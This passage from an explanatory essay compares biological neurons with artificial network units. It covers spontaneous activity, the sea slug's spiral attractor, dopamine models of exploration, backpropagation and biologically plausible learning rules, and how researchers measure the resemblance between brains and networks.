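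Humphries proposes in the book that spontaneous spikes help the brain to perceive and react in time by predicting what comes next. One way they could do this is by bringing neurons closer to their firing threshold. A neuron 20 millivolts below threshold needs about 40 typical inputs of half a millivolt, arriving close together, before it fires. If ongoing activity has already brought it to within 5 millivolts, about ten are enough, so it would respond faster to an expected event. The mouse recordings show that the visual cortex has a great deal of structured activity of its own, which Stringer and colleagues linked to the animals' behaviour, but they don't show that this activity predicts anything.

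A unit can also produce output when all its inputs are zero. A rectified linear unit with a bias of 0.2, for example, outputs 0.2. But it outputs the same 0.2 on every run, and nothing between runs. Gebhardt and colleagues draw the same contrast between spiking networks, whose units keep operating without input, and most deep networks, which are active only while data passes through them.

### Recurrence in a sea slug

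Humphries has studied self-sustaining activity in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which escapes from danger with a slow, arching gallop. Bruno, Frost and Humphries (2017), in *A spiral attractor network drives rhythmic locomotion*, removed the central nervous systems of ten animals and briefly stimulated a tail nerve three times in each. The stimulus set off the neural activity that would normally drive the gallop, although no muscles were attached. They used a voltage-sensitive dye to record 120 to 180 neurons at a time, about a tenth of the network, for 90 seconds after each stimulus.

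Describing what 150 neurons are doing at one moment takes 150 numbers, but the neurons' activity overlapped so much that four to eight numbers usually captured 80 per cent of the variation. When plotted using these few numbers, the activity went round in a loop about every 10 seconds, and the loops gradually shrank into a spiral. In some recordings, spontaneous disturbances knocked the activity off course. It settled back into regular looping in 17 cases, and in 14 of those it returned to the same loop. Mathematicians call a pattern that draws activity back in this way an attractor. Bruno and colleagues could also use the spiral alone to forecast the firing of a nerve that leads to the neck muscles.

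Artificial networks can have loops as well. In a recurrent network, the activations at one step become inputs at the next. Two units with no squashing function are enough to make a spiral:

x_next = 0.78x − 0.57y

y_next = 0.57x + 0.78y

The point (x, y) starts at x = 1 and y = 0, and each step turns it by about 36 degrees and brings it slightly closer to zero. After ten steps it has gone round once and is about 70 per cent as far from zero as it was at the start. If each step lasts one second, the period matches the sea slug's, though the rate of shrinking in this example is arbitrary. Humphries himself notes that recurrent networks of point neurons can approximate a very broad class of systems that change over time.

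A recurrent artificial network that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs will normally use every unit the same way each time. In the sea slug, however, neurons that contributed strongly to one bout could contribute less than half as much to another, while the spiral stayed much the same. Bruno and colleagues concluded that the network as a whole generates the rhythm, not a few cells that each generate it. They found no fixed core of such cells in the part they recorded, the upper surface of one cluster of neurons. *A Single Central Pattern Generator* later identified particular neurons inside the cluster that help generate the rhythm and whose axons form a loop. The two findings are compatible if those cells produce the rhythm together, but they make it less likely that every neuron is interchangeable.

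Language models write text in a different kind of loop. A model calculates one word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and processes the longer text to get the next one. The computer may keep intermediate results to save work, but these only stay in memory until the next calculation begins. Software can call a model repeatedly for hours, as AI agents do, but all activity stops when the calls stop, whereas the sea slug's neurons were firing before anyone stimulated the tail nerve.

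### What dopamine changes

Neuromodulators can alter how a whole network behaves without rewiring it. Bruno and colleagues suggest that serotonin may reconfigure the sea slug's network so that it can sustain the gallop. In 2012, Humphries and colleagues modelled dopamine's effects on the choice between sticking with an option known to be good and trying another that might be better.

The model represents the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. They constantly inhibit their targets and select an action by easing the inhibition on it. Each possible action sends a signal, c, to two groups of neurons in the striatum, where most input arrives. One group has D1 dopamine receptors and the other has D2 receptors. With the dopamine level λ set between 0 and 1, the inputs become:

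- D1 neurons: c(1 + λ)
- D2 neurons: c(1 − λ)

At a dopamine level of 0.8, a signal of 0.5 therefore acts like 0.9 on the D1 group and 0.1 on the D2 group. Humphries and colleagues ran the model on 100 random sets of signals for ten actions. More dopamine consistently shifted the probabilities towards the action with the strongest signal, which means more exploitation and less exploration.

They compare this with a standard formula for choosing between actions with learned values Q:

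probability of action i = e^(βQi) / Σj e^(βQj)

If two actions have values of 0.6 and 0.4, the chooser picks the better one 55 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 88 per cent of the time when β is 10. Raising β makes the chooser act more decisively on the same values. Language models use the same formula to pick the next word, where 1/β is called the temperature.

In the model, dopamine scales a whole group's inputs at once, in opposite directions for the two groups. Multiplying a signal by 1 + λ has the same immediate effect as multiplying its connection's weight by that amount, but the weight itself, which stores what the network has learned, doesn't change, so the old responses return when the dopamine level falls. A standard unit has no input that does this. Dopamine also acts as a teaching signal in the brain, but Humphries and colleagues left that role out. Changing dopamine in a simulated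 learning task still altered how well the simulated subjects appeared to learn, because their choices determined which rewards they discovered, and a moderate level worked best.

The evidence from animals and people is mixed. Cinotti, Fresno and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats*, found that blocking dopamine receptors greatly increased random choices without affecting learning, which fits the model. Khamassi worked on both the model and the rat study. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson’s increases directed but not random exploration* fits less well, because β controls randomness, not the deliberate search for information. Even in the model, more dopamine led to more exploration with some settings for the brain areas that receive the basal ganglia's output.

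Other neuromodulators act elsewhere in the cell. Acetylcholine, for example, can change how noisy a network is by changing how often connections fail. In a simulation of the neocortex, *Data-Driven Modeling of Cholinergic Modulation of Neural Microcircuits* found that excitatory connections failed 22.6 per cent of the time on average without acetylcholine and 61 per cent at the highest level tested.

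### Single neurons or populations

The sea slug's neurons are changeable but its spiral is stable, which raises the question of what does the computing. Humphries distinguishes two answers in the 2020 paper. Under the weak principle, a small set of shared patterns is a convenient summary of many neurons. Under the strong principle, the brain computes with those patterns, and a single neuron's apparent preference for, say, turning left is a by-product of its part in them.

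Some of the best evidence for the strong principle comes from the leech. Briggman and colleagues found neurons whose activity differed sharply between swimming and crawling, but changing the voltage of those neurons did not affect which one the nervous system produced. They then identified the neuron that contributed most to separating the two patterns of population activity. Lowering its voltage favoured swimming, and raising it favoured crawling.

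Counting the patterns will not settle the matter because, as Humphries shows, the 128 in the mouse recordings can look like many or few. They amount to only about 1 per cent of the number of neurons, and a method that allowed for curved relationships might need fewer still. But the recordings were made at only two frames a second, and finer time-steps would probably reveal more. A macaque's primary motor cortex has about 50 million neurons, so even a hundredfold reduction would leave 500,000 dimensions.

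If the strong principle is right, simple units look much better as models of the brain. Humphries calls the neuron in most recurrent networks a "cartoon", yet such networks can reproduce the shared patterns recorded from cortex. That makes dendritic computation a puzzle, he writes, because a population wouldn't seem to need it. It also wouldn't seem to need the 117 classes of neuron that one survey found in mouse cortex, or spikes timed to the microsecond. He proposes that the brain follows both principles, and he doesn't conclude that these details are useless. In his proposal, the strong principle is most evident in systems that control simple movements or track simple quantities, such as the direction an animal is facing.

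More recently, in The Transmitter's *The challenge of defining a neural population*, Humphries argues that "population" usually means whichever neurons the researchers happened to record. He would prefer to draw the boundaries between groups of neurons that barely influence each other's activity. These boundaries would move, unlike the layers of an artificial network, which an engineer fixes in place. During deep sleep, for example, neurons across many millimetres of cortex begin to oscillate together, and groups that were independent when the animal was awake merge into one.

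## Whether the differences matter: learning, likeness and performance

If populations of neurons do much of the brain's computing, as Humphries suspects, some of the detail inside each cell may not matter for what a brain can do. Engineers might also gain nothing by copying it. Scientists disagree about both points, even when they agree about the biology.

Matthew Cobb, the historian who dismissed the 1943 scheme, told Quanta Magazine about a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that signals how far the body has stretched by firing faster the more it stretches. This graded response is stronger evidence against an on-or-off unit than against a modern one, which also outputs a graded number. Cobb also argues that each maggot comes to know different things because it learns by dealing with its surroundings, and he doesn't think training on a set of facts gives a machine this kind of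 knowledge. That objection is harder to answer by changing the unit. In the same article, the computational neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov calls artificial networks "huge simplifications", and Mac Shine of the University of Sydney adds that some of the brain's chemical signalling has no obvious place in them.

Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, sees more in common between units and neurons. He told Hurt, in *AI and the Human Brain*, that units do "something like what actual neurons do", and that this is more than a metaphor. He likens the transformer to a purée of two brain areas, the cortex and the hippocampus, which stores detailed memories. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* takes nearly the opposite view. It describes transformers as strikingly unlike brains because they have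 no internal activity that unfolds over time, and predicts that AI and neuroscience will keep diverging.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, spent much of his career trying to understand the brain through artificial networks. According to Analytics India Magazine's *AI Likely to Outsmart Us Before We Decode the Brain*, he no longer believes that making networks more like brains will make them better. One of his reasons is that some of the differences can give digital networks an advantage. Identical copies of a network can learn different things and then share them, which two people can do only slowly, by talking.

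Many of Hinton's colleagues have taken the opposite view. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) urged investment in basic research that joins neuroscience and AI, to speed up progress in AI. A citation analysis in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) found that the connection between the two fields is real and growing.

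Humphries agrees with Cobb and Kozachkov on what a neuron is. In his own research he is closer to O'Reilly, because he has built models from simple units and accepts that networks of "cartoon" neurons can reproduce activity recorded from the cortex. In the quoted passages of his essay, he doesn't address Hinton's question of whether AI should copy the brain.

### How backpropagation works

When a network gives a wrong answer, many weights have contributed to it, and the training algorithm has to determine which to raise and which to lower. In a small network, for example, one input feeds two hidden units, A and B, which both feed a single output unit. The input is 1 and reaches A and B through weights of 0.5, giving each an activation of 0.5. The weights from A and B to the output are 2 and −1, respectively. The correct output is 1.

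1. Run the network forwards. The output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
2. Compare this with the correct answer. The output is too low by 0.5.
3. Send the error back by multiplying it by each hidden unit's outgoing weight. A's error signal is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and B's is 0.5 × −1 = −0.5. More activity in A would therefore help, while more in B would do harm.
4. Change each weight in proportion to the activity that enters it and the error signal of the unit that receives it. With a step size of 0.1, A's input weight rises to 0.6 and B's falls to 0.45. The output weights become 2.025 and −0.975.

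On the next run, the output is 0.78, which is closer to 1. In a deeper network, the third step repeats from layer to layer:

δi = f′(zi) × Σk wki δk

Here δi is the error signal of unit i, wki is the weight from unit i to unit k in the next layer, and f′(zi) is the slope of the activation function, which is 1 in the example. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) explains that working out every weight's share of the error with this method takes about as much computation as running the network forwards once.

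### Why neurons seem unable to do it

In 1989 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wrote that the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation (Quanta Magazine, *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*). The main difficulty is the third step, where A's error signal depends on the weight of 2. In a brain, that weight would belong to a synapse on another cell, and A would have no access to it. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. A second set of connections could carry errors backwards, but their strengths would have to match those of the forward connections, and there is little anatomical evidence for this.

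Backpropagation also needs separate phases. A computer can finish running the network forwards before it sends the errors back, but people keep seeing while they learn. The formula also uses a slope, but *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) notes that a spike is all-or-nothing and has no well-defined slope. And the brain has no teacher that gives each neuron in the motor cortex the correct answer.

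Some of these obstacles are less serious than they look. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues used a method called feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights instead of copies of the forward ones. Suppose these backward weights are 1 for A and 0.5 for B. A's error signal is now 0.5 and B's is 0.25, so B's input weight goes up when it should go down. The output still improves, from 0.5 to 0.60. Over many repetitions, the forward weights line up with the random backward ones. Feedback alignment works on simple problems, but in deeper networks it needs much more data than backpropagation.

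In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues went further, arguing that feedback connections could change the activity of neurons at lower levels, and that each synapse could learn from the resulting difference in activity without any neuron needing access to another's weights. They did not show that the brain learns this way.

### Bursts as a teaching signal

In a 2021 model by Richard Naud, Blake Richards and colleagues, dendrites help solve the problem. The model builds on the fact that neurons sometimes send several spikes in a quick burst. According to Quanta Magazine's *Neuron Bursts Can Mimic Famous AI Learning Strategy*, the dendrites at the bottom of each model neuron treat a burst as a single spike, so ordinary information keeps moving up through the network. The dendrites at the top respond only to bursts, which carry the teaching signal down. Neurons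 higher up make bursts more or less likely in the cells below them. Frequent bursts strengthen a cell's connections and infrequent ones weaken them. Because the two signals can pass each other, the network never has to pause.

In simulations, the model learned the exclusive-or function and classified images almost as accurately as backpropagation did. If brains do learn this way, dendrites would help determine how a neuron's synapses change, as well as its current output. This role in learning goes beyond Humphries's description of dendrites.

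Theorists have since developed several models related to the burst model. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) extends the idea across a hierarchy of cortical areas. In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, simulated dendrites calculate an error by subtracting local inhibition from top-down excitation. De Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2025), in *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex*, favour a scheme in which feedback gives a neuron a target level of activity instead of an error. These models can't all be right, and success in a simulation doesn't show which one is. They also haven't displaced backpropagation in engineering. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* concludes that no alternative yet matches its combination of scale, generality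 and suitability for existing hardware.

### O'Reilly's theory and a test in mouse tissue

O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, makes what he calls a deliberately provocative claim, that only one current theory explains learning in the neocortex at every level from mathematics to chemistry. It is his own. In this theory, the brain first predicts what is about to happen and then registers what does happen, in a cycle of about 200 milliseconds. Both take place in the same neurons. Many weak inputs from the cortex set up the prediction in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus deep in the brain, and a few very strong inputs then impose the outcome. Two-way connections spread the change through the cortex, and each synapse adjusts according to

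change in weight = x₂y₂ − x₁y₁

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is that of the receiving neuron, and 1 and 2 stand for the prediction and the outcome. If the sender stays at 0.5 while the receiver goes from 0.4 to 0.6, the result is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the synapse gets stronger. If both stay at 0.9, the result is zero. This differs from the older rule that Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, often summarized as "neurons that fire together, wire together", under which two very active neurons should strengthen their connection.

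Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested the rule in slices of mouse hippocampus in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026). They stimulated the incoming fibres at 25 or 50 pulses a second for 100 milliseconds, then at the same or the other rate for another 100 milliseconds, while passing a weaker or stronger current into the receiving cell to match. After ten repetitions, they waited about half an hour and measured the response again.

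| Activity in the two halves | Average response afterwards, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Low, then high | 42% stronger |
| High, then low | 27% weaker |
| Low throughout | 12% stronger, not a significant change |
| High throughout | 9% stronger, not a significant change |

The pattern fits the theory, and Hebb's rule cannot easily explain why the same total activity had opposite effects depending on its order. But the experiment used only 11 to 18 cells for each pattern. The gap between "low, then high" and "high throughout", the most important comparison for the case against Hebb's rule, is only about twice its standard error. The tissue also came from the hippocampus, not the neocortex, and the researchers imposed the activity. The experiment therefore tests the theory's learning rule at single synapses, not the larger claim that predictions and outcomes spread through the cortex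 and train it. O'Reilly himself calls for more experiments.

### Dopamine and individual error signals

The brain does have at least one well-known error signal. Dopamine neurons become more active when an action turns out better than expected. In the simplest version of the theory, the signal is the reward received minus the reward expected. If an animal expects a reward of 0.4, the error is +0.6 when it gets 1 and −0.4 when it gets nothing.

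This signal spreads widely, so many neurons receive much the same message. But in the small network above, A and B needed opposite instructions. Pieter Roelfsema of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience proposes that attention addresses this by marking the neurons responsible for an action, so that only they respond to the dopamine. He told Quanta that a network trained this way learns two to three times more slowly than one trained with backpropagation.

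Humphries's 2012 dopamine model left out this teaching role. The quoted passages of his essay are about how a neuron computes, not how it learns.

The best evidence for individual instructions comes from living mice. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, connected a few neurons in each of six mice to a striped pattern on a screen. More activity in one group of four or five cells turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and more activity in another group turned it away. The researchers had therefore decided which neurons helped and which did harm, whereas nobody knows this in an ordinary task.

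As the mice learned, Francioni and colleagues compared the signals in the upper dendrites with those near the cell bodies. When the error was shrinking, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the harmful ones, and this reversed when the error was growing. The pattern appeared in all six mice. They then used light to activate cells that inhibit the upper dendrites, which abolished the signals and disrupted learning. According to MIT, where they did the work, neuroscientists had doubted whether living circuits were precise enough to send tailored signals to individual neurons.

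This shows that the cortex can treat neurons differently according to their part in a task, as backpropagation does, but not that it uses backpropagation. The signals followed changes in the error, not the error itself, and Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals come from. It is also unclear whether the signals cause synapses to change or are just part of the neurons' ongoing computation, because inhibiting the dendrites could disrupt learning in either case.

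*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) reports less support for backpropagation in people. The study tried to match the error signals of a vision network to brain recordings from people looking at photographs. In backpropagation, errors start at the top layer and move down, but the brain responses did not follow this order. That counts against a literal version of the theory. However, people looking at photographs may not be learning much, and a brain that learned from small changes in activity might leave few traces in a scan.

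Observing networks as they learn may be a better test. Daniel Yamins and colleagues at Stanford analysed 1,056 artificial networks and found that they could identify the learning rule from the activity of some of the units over time. Experimenters might be able to record enough neurons in monkeys to try the same thing.

### When networks and brains respond alike

Two systems can learn in different ways and still end up with similar activity. To measure the similarity, researchers present the same sentences or pictures to a network and a brain, and then try to predict each brain response from the network's activations:

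predicted response = b1a1 + b2a2 + ... + bnan

The a's are activations, and the b's are weights that the researchers fit using some of the items before testing the formula on the rest. Ev Fedorenko of MIT and colleagues have found similarities of this kind between language models and the brain, and among different artificial networks.

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) investigated what the similarity depends on by comparing language models of eight sizes, at many stages of training, with the language network, a set of brain areas that respond to language. As the models learned the rules of language, they predicted the network's activity better. Their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving through training, but had a weaker connection with the match to the brain. Once a model's language ability exceeded that of humans, getting better at predicting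 the next word was no longer associated with a closer match. So a model can become more capable without becoming more like this part of the brain. That fits Hinton's view, although the brain does much of its reasoning outside the language network.

Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada has shown that the usual comparison can also overstate how closely a network resembles the brain. A network with ten units could predict a neuron perfectly if only one of them matched it, because the formula would give the other nine weights of zero. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore reversed the test, using neurons in the visual cortex of macaques to predict the units of vision networks. Many units had no good match in the recorded brain activity, even in networks that predicted the neurons well. Part of such a network resembles the brain, but the rest may be doing something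 else.

Even a good match in both directions would not show that the mechanisms are the same. The neuron with two squaring branches and the three threshold units that replaced it give the same answers to the same pairs of inputs, so nobody could tell them apart from their outputs alone. A brain and a network may also respond alike because the images they are shown are alike. Two photographs of dogs have so much in common that almost any system that recognizes dogs will treat them similarly. To compare the mechanisms, researchers have to examine the steps between input and output or interfere with them, as Briggman's group did when they changed the voltage of single neurons in the leech.

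This has become a practical question for neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on large networks trained on brain recordings, and that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink have all released or started building one this year. In November Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. ChatGPT gives some reason to doubt that predictive models will explain the brain. Its developers know all its weights, but *The brain holds no exclusive rights* points out that this has not quickly led to a deep understanding of how it works.

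### What AI's results in mathematics mean for the argument

Srikanth Ramaswamy, who wants to add biological detail to artificial networks, told Quanta that they have "no way to reason" as a human brain does. Results from 2026 make it very hard to argue that difficult reasoning requires complicated neurons. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

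These systems have no dendritic spikes or neuromodulators, yet they solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so solving those problems does not require either. The systems may not reason as people do, but Ramaswamy's claim would then be about the way they reason rather than how well they do it.

Language models also do more than sum their inputs. Their attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, multiplies activations by one another. Ma and colleagues used similar products, between pairs of synapses, to copy a neuron with a much smaller network. So the results leave open whether summing alone, which could be enough in principle, would have been enough in practice. But they show that engineers can get what they need from a general mathematical operation, without reproducing the anatomy of a cell.

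The results also leave open whether complicated neurons would do the same work using less energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Kozachkov warns that energy comparisons are difficult, because it isn't clear whether to count the hundreds of millions of years of evolution as part of a brain's training. Still, biological details can be useful without being necessary. Ramaswamy's group found that networks learned better when their units fired at different rates, and artificial dendrites have reduced the number of weights that small image classifiers need. The Transmitter (2024) describes a similar argument from Anthony Zador, that evolution and development could suggest ways to learn from less data and that spikes could save energy.

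The mathematics counts against the Neatorama blogger's conclusion that complicated neurons explain why brains are so much more powerful than any AI, but it doesn't bear on whether Humphries describes neurons correctly. Testing his claim about dendrites requires stimulating them, as researchers did in rat tissue in 2004, and a proof about fluid flow would be correct whatever they found.
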